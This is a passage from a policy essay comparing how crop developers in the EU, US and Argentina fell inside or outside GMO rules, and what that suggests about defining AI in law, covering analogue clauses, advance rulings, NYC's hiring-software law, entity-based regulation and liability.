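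The ruling probably pushed some commercial development out of Europe, but nobody has measured how much. Europe was already a poor market for any crop with a GMO label, and the ruling ended companies' hope that edited crops would avoid the label.

### Scientists, seed companies and their opponents

Plant scientists mostly condemned the 2018 ruling. The European Plant Science Organisation, which represents 200 research institutions, said it was disappointed, and 116 institutions wrote to the Commission's president, according to *European Court of Justice delivers no justice to Europe on genome‐edited crops*. They mainly argue that the law treats the less precise technique more leniently. Puchta writes that plants from classical mutagenesis contain thousands of mutations, while CRISPR causes few or no mutations outside its target.

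This is a good argument about a single plant, but it doesn't fully address the Court's reasoning. The judges were also concerned about how quickly editing could create new varieties, and a technique that is safer for each plant can still put more untested plants into fields. They relied on radiation breeding's record over decades of actual use, and did not find the technique safer in itself.

Seed companies and the main farming organisations support the 2026 law. Copa and Cogeca, which represent farmers and agricultural co-operatives, called it a "landmark decision", according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*. They expect hardier crops that need less pesticide.

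Opponents see a loss of choice and control. A statement in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) says that Parliament "failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders". Shoppers won't be able to tell from the label whether bread contains category 1 wheat. Smaller breeders worry about patents, because a company can patent an edited plant and restrict who breeds from it. Under the regulation, developers must disclose the patents they know of and state whether they will license their own, but they don't have to grant licences. Organic growers kept their ban on edited plants, and seed will be labelled to help them observe it. Unavoidable traces of category 1 plants won't break organic rules.

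Enforcing the ban will depend on paperwork. As the regulation acknowledges, no laboratory test can distinguish two plants with identical DNA, whether the DNA came from nature, conventional breeding or editing. A test can find a broken *MLO* gene in barley but can't show what broke it. Some scientists called the 2018 ruling impossible to enforce for the same reason. Their claim is too strong for European companies, because inspectors can examine their records, but it is nearly true for grain imported from countries that don't require developers to declare editing.

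### Long use as a reason for exclusion

EU rules on crops and on AI both treat long use of a technique as a reason to exclude it from regulation. Recital 17 does this for mutagenesis, and the Commission's AI guidelines suggest that many years of established use may show that a system isn't AI. The crop exclusion also requires a safety record, and the Court's reading of it is binding, while the AI guidelines are not. The Court has explained when an updated technique stops counting as the old one, but the guidelines don't, so a developer who adds something new to a decades-old statistical method has to guess whether the result counts as AI.

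Gene-edited crops and AI software differ in what an inspector can learn from the finished product. Edited barley may be identical to bred barley, whereas AI techniques usually leave evidence in the software. An inspector could easily tell the flood laboratory's network, with its million weights, from a set of river equations. The closest software equivalent to the edited barley is a single number whose origin is hidden. If the equations give a channel a roughness of 0.035, an inspector can't tell from the code whether an engineer took that figure from a handbook or a computer fitted it to past floods.

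Breeders also have more to gain from an exclusion than most software developers do, because a plant that counts as a GMO and is not exempt needs official consent before anyone can grow it outdoors.

For edited plants, the EU has now replaced its test of how old the technique is with limits on genetic changes, which a laboratory can check by sequencing the plant's DNA. The Commission can change those limits, but it must first publish a scientific review showing that they no longer match what occurs in nature or conventional breeding. The Commission's AI guidelines set no comparable limit on how much a system can learn and still count as ordinary software.

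## How did crop developers in the Americas stay outside GMO rules?

The United States regulates engineered organisms under general laws rather than a dedicated one like the EU's GMO directive. In 1986 the White House divided oversight among three agencies. The Environmental Protection Agency oversees plants that produce pesticides, and the Food and Drug Administration handles food safety. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, controls who may plant an engineered crop outdoors or ship it across state lines.

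### The plant-pest trigger

APHIS wrote its rules in 1987 under a 1957 law against plant pests, such as insects, fungi, bacteria and viruses that damage plants. Maize isn't a pest, but the tools engineers used on it were pests or parts of them. Engineers usually inserted new genes with *Agrobacterium tumefaciens*, a bacterium that causes tumours in plants, and often switched those genes on with DNA from a plant virus. They first removed the bacterium's tumour-causing genes, so its use revealed little about how the finished crop would behave.

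The definition of a "regulated article" in APHIS's *Movement of Certain Genetically Engineered Organisms* (2025) is in force again after a four-year break. It covers an organism altered with recombinant DNA if a plant pest was the source of the new DNA, the recipient or the means of transfer. It also covers unclassified organisms and anything the agency has reason to believe is a pest. A developer must get a permit or notify APHIS before releasing a regulated article. To remove an organism from regulation permanently, the developer must petition for "nonregulated status" and supply extensive data.

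The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) explains that the rules originally covered most engineered plants because most developers used pest material. But whether the rules apply depends on how a plant was made. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* notes that APHIS could treat two identical products differently if one developer used *Agrobacterium* and the other used a gene gun, which fires DNA into plant cells on metal particles.

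### Asking "Am I Regulated?"

By the early 2000s, plant breeders could avoid using pests or remove the pest DNA from the finished plant, according to *Agricultural biotechnology in the courts*. Some wrote to APHIS to check that the rules didn't apply to them, and the agency replied by letter. This became a voluntary procedure called "Am I Regulated?".

APHIS's *Am I Regulated (AIR) Questions and Answers* tells developers to send a description of the organism, the engineering method, and evidence that the organism doesn't meet the definition of a regulated article. Officials use this information to decide only whether the organism is a regulated article. If it is, all the engineering rules apply, and if it isn't, none do. Officials needn't consider, for example, whether a herbicide-tolerant grass will lead people to spray more.

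*Genome Edited Crops Touch the Market* counts 86 inquiries to APHIS between 2010 and June 2020. The agency exempted more than 35 genome-edited products. Applicants included large agricultural companies, but also many smaller firms and academic institutions. They typically had an answer within three to six months. In nearly every reply, APHIS advised them to consult the other two agencies.

Many edited organisms were nevertheless regulated for at least part of their development. *Meeting report of the OECD conference on "Genome Editing"* lists more than 350 permits and notifications for them by 2017, many involving *Agrobacterium*. A developer can use the bacterium to deliver an editing tool, then breed its DNA out of the plant, after which the plant no longer meets the definition.

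### Scotts' bluegrass

In September 2010 the lawn-care company Scotts Miracle-Gro asked APHIS to confirm that its rules did not cover a Kentucky bluegrass engineered to tolerate the weedkiller glyphosate. APHIS's *Scotts Miracle-Gro Co.; Regulatory Status of Kentucky Bluegrass Genetically Engineered* (2011) records that the tolerance gene came from thale cress and other genetic material came from rice and maize. Neither bluegrass nor any of these plants is a pest, and Scotts had inserted the DNA with a gene gun. In July 2011 APHIS agreed that the grass fell outside its rules.

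Scotts redesigned the grass, which still contained a gene from another species, as older GMOs did, but was made from different parts. The replacement of bacterial and viral DNA with plant DNA is evidence that the company was avoiding the rules. Its use of a gene gun alone wouldn't prove this, because breeders had used gene guns on grasses for years. Scotts also stated, in a letter about a second bluegrass, that it had used neither *Agrobacterium* nor any other regulated pest. It planned to begin field trials of that grass in May 2012. Unlike with the bluegrasses, Scotts and Monsanto had to petition APHIS to deregulate a creeping bentgrass that tolerated the same weedkiller.

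The redesign made the grass no safer. Gene guns are less predictable than *Agrobacterium* and often insert several broken copies of a gene, according to a Bayer researcher in Ledford's *USDA Denies It Can Cut Genetically Modified Grass*. The rule therefore favoured the less precise tool. But the researcher also said that *Agrobacterium* was still the industry's preferred tool, so most developers weren't changing their methods to avoid the rules. Scotts had no plans to sell this variety. Bill Freese of the Center for Food Safety, which campaigns for stricter rules, expected the "loophole" to widen as companies moved away from using plant pests to modify crops.

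### The mushroom that browns slowly

Yinong Yang, a plant pathologist at Penn State University, used CRISPR to delete a few base pairs (the units of DNA) from a white button mushroom. The deletion disabled one of six genes for an enzyme that turns mushrooms brown and cut the enzyme's activity by 30 per cent, according to Scientific American's *Gene-Edited CRISPR Mushroom Escapes U.S. Regulation*.

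At an APHIS official's suggestion, Yang met with the agency in October 2015, and he sent his inquiry later that month. The agency replied on 13 April 2016 that it did not consider the mushroom regulated. Agri-Pulse (2016) reported that the agency had found no introduced genetic material in the mushroom and no threat as a plant pest. The mushroom was the first CRISPR-edited organism to receive this answer, but about 30 other engineered organisms had received it in the previous five years, including several edited with older tools.

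Yang told the agency exactly what he had done, so he didn't relabel anything. The mushroom is closer to redesign, because it lacks the foreign DNA that older GMOs contain. However, nothing suggests that he chose CRISPR to avoid the rules. CRISPR is a good way to disable one gene, and regulators couldn't have anticipated it when they wrote the rules in 1987.

### The SECURE rule

APHIS had known for years that its trigger was out of date. It announced a review in 2004 and proposed new rules in 2008, but withdrew them in 2015 after receiving more than 88,000 comments. In January 2017 it proposed rules again, warning that harmful plants "may entirely escape regulation" if their developers used no pest. It withdrew that proposal within the year, citing concerns that it would hinder innovation.

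The third attempt succeeded in May 2020. Under the SECURE rule, APHIS looked at the new trait and how it worked in the plant, instead of asking whether a pest had been involved. *Divergence and convergence in international regulatory policies regarding genome-edited food* lists the changes that made an edited plant exempt:

- a change that results when the cell repairs a cut without a template from the developer;
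- the replacement of a single base pair;
- a gene, or a version of a gene, already known in the plant's gene pool.

The agency could also exempt other changes that conventional breeding might achieve. It exempted plants that it had cleared through "Am I Regulated?" letters, and any new plant with the same combination of species, trait and biochemical mechanism as one it had already found to pose no pest risk. Developers could decide for themselves that a plant was exempt, or ask for written confirmation within 120 days. By late 2024, at least 99 new engineered plants had been exempted.

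### Why the court struck it down

Farming and environmental groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 Judge James Donato of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California annulled the rule for two main reasons.

One concerned noxious weeds, a legal category for plants that harm crops, livestock, public health or the environment. APHIS lists these weeds by species or other botanical group, so its weed rules treat an engineered plant and its ordinary relatives alike. To regulate Scotts' engineered grass as a weed, the agency would apparently have had to restrict ordinary Kentucky bluegrass too. In 2008 and 2017, APHIS had argued that its rules on engineered plants should cover weed risks. In 2020 it left weed risks out of those rules and wrote that the existing weed rules had "functioned well", without addressing the problems it had described earlier. The judge held that the law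 didn't require APHIS to include weeds, but that the agency had to explain why it had changed its position.

The other reason concerned the exemption for changes that breeders could make conventionally. APHIS had relied on a 1989 scientific report in assuming that conventional breeding poses acceptable risks. A 2002 National Academy of Sciences study, also in the agency's files, had concluded that this assumption was "not scientifically justified". The rule didn't mention the conflict.

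Neither finding means that edited plants are dangerous or that an exemption for them is illegal. Donato wrote that APHIS could take the same position again if it gave adequate reasons. He upheld its decision not to require field-test data because the agency had acknowledged the contrary evidence and answered it using thirty years of its own risk assessments. But APHIS hadn't explained how he could remove only the faulty parts, so he annulled the whole rule. Decisions the agency had already made remained valid.

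### The rules in late 2026

The 1987 trigger took effect again on the day of the judgment, and APHIS restored the old text to its regulations in June 2025. APHIS has also resumed the letters. Developers who are unsure whether they are regulated can inquire through *Am I Regulated?*, and the agency generally answers within 120 days.

For many edited plants, the judgment made little difference. Under the agency's current guidance, an organism is unregulated if it isn't a pest, or likely to be one, and contains no foreign DNA. This includes plants whose developers have removed all the foreign DNA used during editing.

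The judgment affects plants with foreign genes more. Under SECURE, a new foreign trait needed review whichever tool the developer had used, unless the agency had already cleared the same combination. Now the tool matters again, so it seems developers can avoid review as Scotts did. The groups that sued wanted stricter control, but the judgment weakened it on this point.

Developers who do use pest material are petitioning again. *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (Bergeson, 2026) describes a request from the seed company Pioneer to deregulate an insect-resistant maize. The agency's draft assessment found the plant unlikely to pose a greater pest risk than ordinary maize. A month earlier, APHIS had deregulated an African marigold with red flowers, according to *APHIS Deregulates African Marigold Engineered to Produce Red Flowers* (Bergeson,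 2026).

### Argentina's question

In May 2015 Argentina became the first country to adopt rules specifically for gene editing and other new breeding techniques. Officials ask whether the product contains a "new combination of genetic material", a phrase from the Cartagena Protocol, an international treaty on GMOs. *Advancements in genomic crop techniques and considerations for regulation and food safety* explains that the phrase means a stable insertion of a DNA construct into the genome. A small deletion doesn't count, and a foreign gene counts only if it is still present in the final product.

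The table compares the tests. Its entries for the two grasses under SECURE and in Argentina are readings of the rules, not official decisions.

| Plant | US plant-pest trigger | SECURE rule | Argentina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass with a thale cress gene, inserted with *Agrobacterium* | Regulated | Review, unless already cleared | GMO |
| The same grass, made with a gene gun and no pest DNA | Outside | Review, unless already cleared | GMO |
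| Barley with a small edited deletion and no foreign DNA | Outside | Exempt | Not a GMO |

A biosafety committee examines each case. *Global regulatory trends of genome editing technology in agriculture and food* notes that the committee may ask other departments to consider extra measures for a crop with unusual characteristics, even if it isn't a GMO. A developer can also ask for a decision at the design stage. Officials then check the finished product against the plan, according to *Global regulatory policies for animal biotechnology*.

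### Who applied in Argentina

*Gene Editing Regulation and Innovation Economics* (Whelan, Gutti and Lema, 2020) compared products that had received a "not a GMO" decision over about three years with the GMOs that Argentina had approved over 23 years, starting in 1996.

| | GMOs | Products of new techniques, not GMOs |
|---|---|---|
| Main developers | Multinationals, the only successful applicants for two decades | About half from Argentine public institutes and small firms; most of the rest from small foreign firms |
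| Concentration | One company had 40 per cent of GM crops | One public institute had 23 per cent; most others had one or two products |
| Typical products | Herbicide-tolerant or insect-resistant soya, maize and cotton | More kinds of crops and traits, plus animals and microbes |

More developers had already obtained decisions for the new products than had won approval for GMOs in 23 years. Whelan and colleagues found that decisions on the new products were accumulating at a faster yearly rate than GMO approvals had in any period. They concluded that Argentina's approach was "already stimulating local innovation processes".

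The figures fit that conclusion but don't prove it. *Regulatory approaches for genome edited agricultural plants in select countries and jurisdictions* mentions only a couple of dozen cases. CRISPR is also cheaper and easier than older methods, so small laboratories might have entered the field under many different rules, and the study includes no comparison with a country that regulates edited crops as GMOs.

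The comparison of speed is even weaker, because Whelan and colleagues counted decisions per year, not how long each product took to develop. An approved GMO has passed a safety assessment that takes years, whereas a "not a GMO" decision only classifies a product, and some of the products counted were unfinished projects with preliminary decisions. The study also leaves out the few products of new techniques that officials classed as GMOs. Two of its three authors worked in the government's biotechnology directorate, though they wrote in a personal capacity. Goberna, Whelan and colleagues (2022), in *Genomic Editing*, also report growing interest from local developers, but they too were officials responsible for the policy.

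### How the definitions steered research

The evidence is strongest that rules affect which methods developers choose. Scotts removed the one ingredient that the American rule named, much as Nvidia later reduced the one speed that the first chip controls limited. Argentina's test gives developers a reason to leave out foreign genes, but not to switch from *Agrobacterium* to a gene gun. That may influence which traits they pursue. None of the new products in the Argentine study resisted insects, although biology explains much of this, since insect-resistant crops usually need a bacterial gene.

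Small developers benefited in both countries, probably because a letter costs far less than a full application. Most applicants in Argentina had never dealt with the regulator before. A university like Penn State could get an answer in under six months, while GMO approval usually took years. An early answer can matter as much as a favourable one. Whelan and colleagues think that preliminary decisions help developers estimate their costs and attract investors.

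### Why letters would work less well for software

An AI regulator could offer similar letters to companies unsure whether their software counts as AI, but the procedure suits crops better than software. Yang's mushroom will still lack the same few base pairs in ten years, so the answer he received in 2016 remains useful. A company that updates its software every week would release 17 versions in the 120 days that APHIS generally needs to reply. Most updates wouldn't affect the answer, but replacing hand-written rules with a trained network would, and someone would have to decide which updates require a new letter. Argentina's design-stage opinions wouldn't avoid this problem, because they depend on a final check of the finished product, and software that its developer keeps updating has no final version to check.

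The number of inquiries would also be much larger for AI. APHIS received fewer than nine a year, partly because engineering a plant takes a laboratory and several growing seasons. Anyone with a laptop can fit a regression in an afternoon and ask a regulator whether it counts as AI.

A letter would also settle less under the EU's AI Act than it does under APHIS's rules. Once APHIS decides that a grass isn't a regulated article, the grass stays outside the genetic engineering rules whether it grows on a golf course or in a garden. If the flood laboratory got a letter confirming that its network is an AI system, it still wouldn't know what it has to do, because that depends mostly on how someone uses the network.

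## How can lawmakers prevent relabelling, and at what cost?

Scotts changed the ingredients of its grass and Nvidia lowered one speed specification of its chips, and both products fell outside rules that covered very similar products. Lawmakers can let an agency revise what a rule covers, extend a law to cover close substitutes, or have an official decide who is covered. They can also regulate companies instead of products, or make people pay for harm regardless of the technique that caused it. Each of these remedies can burden people who weren't trying to avoid the law.

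### Letting an agency move the line

A legislature can set out a law's purpose and let an agency adjust the thresholds and lists by regulation. American chip controls work this way, so the Bureau of Industry and Security could extend them to Nvidia's first substitute chips without a vote in Congress. But Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit just under the new limits.

The European Commission can change parts of the EU AI Act by delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. It can amend the computing thresholds this way, as the Center for Data Innovation points out, and add high-risk uses within the areas that the Act already names. But it can't change the definition of an AI system. The 2021 draft would have let the Commission update the definition's list of techniques, but legislators dropped both the list and that power. If banks switched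 to logistic regression to avoid the rules on credit scoring, the Commission could only revise its guidelines, which don't bind courts, or propose an amendment to the Act.

Updating a threshold also doesn't help if the threshold measures the wrong thing. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that training computation thresholds will become a worse guide to a model's ability, however often experts revise them. Their example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that wrote code better than many larger models. Much of its ability came from reinforcement learning and reasoning for longer before it answered. A threshold low enough to cover o1-mini would also have covered many weaker models that took as much computation to train.

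Comments by LawAI, a legal research institute, on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025) report two common objections to letting agencies update legal definitions. Agencies may stretch a law far beyond what legislators intended, and state agencies may lack the knowledge to revise definitions well. LawAI thinks scheduled reviews and fixed procedures can reduce both problems. American courts could also block updates, because they require clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political significance. LawAI thinks defining "frontier AI" could plausibly be such a matter sometimes.

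An agency with the power to update a definition may also be slow to use it. The US Department of Agriculture took sixteen years to replace its rules on engineered crops. Updating a definition in one law also leaves copies of it in other laws unchanged. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) notes that lawmakers often reuse definitions from earlier laws, which is why American statutes still use wording that the OECD has since replaced.

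### Covering close substitutes

A catch-all clause covers things that no list mentions. In export law, such clauses usually depend on how the buyer will use an item. An American company needs a licence to send almost any product, software or technology abroad if it knows that the buyer will use it to develop biological weapons. Suppose a company kept the weights of a genome model like Evo 2 secret. No list mentions these weights, but the company would still need a licence to send them to such a buyer, even if it called the model a statistics tool.

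The clause places little burden on harmless research, because a laboratory that sends its flood network to a foreign weather service has no reason to suspect a weapons programme. Exporters do have to look into suspicious customers, and ignoring warning signs doesn't exempt them. But the clause generally doesn't cover models that anyone can download, and it doesn't stop a company from doing dangerous research in its own country.

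American drug law has a catch-all clause based on similarity. Chemists used to alter a banned drug slightly and sell the result legally, so Congress passed the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act in 1986. It treats an unlisted substance as a banned one if it is meant for human consumption and is "substantially similar" to a listed drug. In practice, prosecutors usually have to show that the two have similar chemical structures. They also usually have to show either that the new substance has a similar effect on the nervous system or that the seller claimed or intended that it would.

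Defendants have often argued that "substantially similar" is too vague for a criminal law. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado accepted this argument in a case about the drug AET, partly because scientists couldn't agree on how to judge whether two chemical structures were similar. Most courts have rejected it.

The Supreme Court dealt with the Act in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). According to the opinion, Stephen McFadden supplied a video store in Virginia with "bath salts", powders that he compared to cocaine and crystal meth. His labels said "not for human consumption", and some said that the product contained no banned compounds or analogues of them. A jury convicted him despite this relabelling.

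The Court set aside the appeal court's ruling because the jury instructions hadn't required prosecutors to prove enough about what the defendant knew. Prosecutors must prove either that a defendant knew the substance was controlled, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue. He needn't have heard of the Analogue Act. McFadden had also argued that the Act was vague, and the Court answered that a knowledge requirement eases that concern and limits prosecutors' discretion. The ruling protects people who don't know what they are selling, but JURIST's *Supreme Court rules prosecutors must prove dealers knew synthetic drugs were illegal* (2015) predicted that it would make convictions harder in cases about modified drugs.

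An analogue clause would have worked well against Nvidia's first substitutes, which were basically the banned chips with slower connections. The H20 would be harder to cover, because it is a poor substitute for the H100 for training models but a good one for running them.

For AI software, the result depends on whether the clause requires a similar structure or only a similar effect. The table is based on a hypothetical law that covers ordinary neural networks and anything "substantially similar" to a neural network that does the same job.

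| Work | Similar structure and effect required | Similar effect enough |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed flood equations | Outside | Covered |
| Flood regression | Disputed | Covered |
| Spiking network trained to forecast floods | Covered | Covered |
| Living neurons trained to forecast floods | Disputed | Covered |
| Simulation of a fly's brain from its wiring | Disputed | Covered, if a trained network could predict the same responses |

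Under the stricter version, people mostly argue about what counts as "structure" instead of what counts as "inference". The looser version ends the argument by covering nearly all scientific software, including river equations that engineers have used for generations.

### The case against broad clauses, and against narrow ones

When a law is worded broadly, researchers who can't tell whether it covers a project may abandon the project, and these losses go unrecorded. Broad wording also gives officials too much discretion, because if many laboratories violate a law's literal terms, a prosecutor can charge only the unpopular ones. The Sanders bill's ban on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence is open to both objections.

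Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill on AI that affects decisions about jobs, loans and other services. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. They concede that a court might have rejected this reading as absurd, but the employer would have had to rely on the court doing so.

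Defenders of broad clauses reply that companies know exactly how far they can go when a limit is precise, as the design of the H20 suggests. Precise rules also favour companies that can afford engineers and lawyers to study them.

The evidence that companies design around narrow rules is stronger than the evidence that broad rules deter science, partly because abandoned projects are harder to observe than redesigned chips. Even the seed companies that complained about the EU's 2018 ruling on gene-edited crops reported much less effect on basic research. The consequences of covering a laboratory by mistake also matter. If a broad clause only requires notifying a regulator, the laboratory has to file some paperwork, but the same wording in a criminal law could send a researcher to prison. Export and drug laws limit their catch-all clauses to people who act knowingly, and a broad AI clause with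 heavy penalties would need the same protection.

### Who decides whether software is covered?

Under most AI laws, developers or users first decide for themselves whether the law applies. New York City has tested this approach with its law on hiring software, *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which it began enforcing in July 2023. The law applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool". An independent auditor must check the tool for racial and sex bias every year, and the employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

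The law covers tools based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, so using regression doesn't obviously exempt a tool. But the tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means that an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore applies if an employer bases 45 per cent of its decision on a computer's score, 35 per cent on an interview and 20 per cent on a CV, but not if the same software's score and the interview each count for 40 per cent.

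For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents as job seekers would. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers.

These numbers are consistent with mass avoidance but don't prove it. An employer that posted nothing may not use such a tool, or may have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't apply to it. It may not know about the law or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have e-mailed its notices, posted an audit where the students couldn't find it, or paid for an audit and hidden the result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider can count employers that comply but not those that break the law. Their sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and 124 of the 391 had no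 job open in New York at the time.

The researchers wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. Nobody checked these answers. One employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs, which is a real change in behaviour that the city may have wanted.

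Employers may also keep bad results private because they fear a discrimination lawsuit more than the city's fines, which are at most $1,500 per violation per day. Auditors compare how often a tool selects different groups. If it selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio is 0.75. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, and only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below that level. In a related study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

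A later audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city had enforced the law poorly. The city received only two complaints in two years, according to Hoodline (2026), perhaps because it was hard to complain. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's hotline misdirected 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls. The state auditors also found at least 17 potential violations among 32 companies where city officials had found only one problem.

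But Timko and Schmidt note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had published audits. The state's findings therefore show that companies which acknowledged the law covered them sometimes followed it badly, but not how many others wrongly excluded themselves. The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted most of the recommendations but declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints.

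The alternative is an advance ruling, in which a regulator decides whether the law applies before the duties begin. American crop developers get these rulings through "Am I Regulated?" letters, and EU customs authorities issue binding rulings on how to classify imported goods. A ruling could settle questions that no court has answered, such as whether a simulation of a fly's brain is an AI system. If the regulator published its reasons, other laboratories could rely on them too.

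New York would have struggled to give such rulings. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the department in charge admitted it had limited technical skill, yet often didn't ask the city's technology office for help in deciding which tools were covered. The city's test for coverage also depends on how much weight an employer gives a tool's score, and the employer can change that weight the day after receiving a ruling.

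Wright and colleagues would remove that problem by covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how it was built or how the employer uses it. A software company could then ask once, on behalf of all its customers, whether the law covers its product. The drawback is that such a broad definition would also cover a spreadsheet that ranks typists by speed.

A less burdensome option is to let people classify themselves but require them to write down their reasons. Under the EU AI Act, a provider that decides its system is not high-risk, even though it is on the high-risk list, must document its reasons and show them to the authorities on request. In New York, a short public statement from each employer that claimed to be outside the law would have given Wright and colleagues most of the information they couldn't find. The EU requires no such statement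 from a provider that decides its software isn't AI.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that build the most advanced models, which would avoid most questions about the models themselves. Their sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. American law already regulates many banks and insurers partly by size, because their products change quickly and a failure in one part of the business can spread.

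Under this approach, regulators wouldn't have to decide whether computing spent on a failed training run counts, or when a modified model becomes a new one. They could also examine risks that aren't tied to a particular model, such as poor protection of a secret algorithm. If a covered company moved its most promising work into a "neuroscience" division, the rules could still apply to that work, because they govern the company's activities as a whole.

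The sample rule still needs a definition of AI research. It refers to models, "particularly deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures", that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. A company that spent $900 million a year on such models and $300 million on brain emulation could argue that it was below the $1 billion limit. But relabelling would work only for companies near the limit. A company such as Anthropic spends so much on computing that no plausible change of labels would bring its research spending below $1 billion.

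Companies might also split their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and banking regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and that such splitting would be obvious because the industry has so few leading companies. California's SB 53 already counts affiliates' revenue when determining whether a developer is large, according to the National Law Review. But the law also keeps a computing threshold, the weakness that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to remove.

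A spending test would exempt almost all university research, including the fly models and the flood network. That is its main benefit for science, but also its main danger, because it would exempt a small laboratory that built a hazardous biological model and anyone who found a way to match the leading models cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous AI outside the leading companies. They argue only that those companies would still need rules of their own.

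### Making people pay for harm

Rules on outcomes can work without a definition of AI. Schuett quotes two American law professors, Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley, who argue that lawmakers don't need to decide whether a car is a robot if they have rules against unsafe driving. Similarly, a reservoir operator whose software opened the gates too late could face the same claim for damages whether the software used a neural network, a regression or fixed equations, although the operator's duties under the EU AI Act might depend on which it used.

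Two American states have applied this idea to hiring, though only partly. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, according to Cunningham and Witt. The rule is based on results but still applies only to "artificial intelligence", which the statute defines broadly. Under a Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027, using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim. Arguing that its software isn't AI would not help an employer in such a case, although the law's separate duty to notify applicants still depends on a definition.

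The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats all software as a product. People injured by defective software can claim compensation without showing that the maker was careless or that the software was AI. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business, which protects most academics who publish code.

Liability can discourage companies from looking for problems, since test results may become evidence against them. New York's employers seem to have recognised this risk. Connecticut lets courts take anti-bias testing into account, which gives employers some reason to test anyway. Small laboratories are less able than large companies to defend a lawsuit, so fear of being sued may deter harmless research as much as a vague definition does.

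*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests that government-licensed private bodies certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over what their customers do with their models. Companies might then argue that their work is frontier AI to get this protection, rather than deny it to avoid regulation, and the definition would have to exclude work that isn't frontier AI.

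Compensation also comes too late for the worst harms. A company that helped someone start a pandemic couldn't pay for the damage, and it would face the same bankruptcy whether the pandemic killed a thousand people or a million. Proving who caused the harm may be impossible if the attacker used several models or one that anyone could download. Liability also has little effect on early research, because publishing a far more efficient learning method injures nobody, and courts would seldom make the laboratory pay for what others built with it years later.
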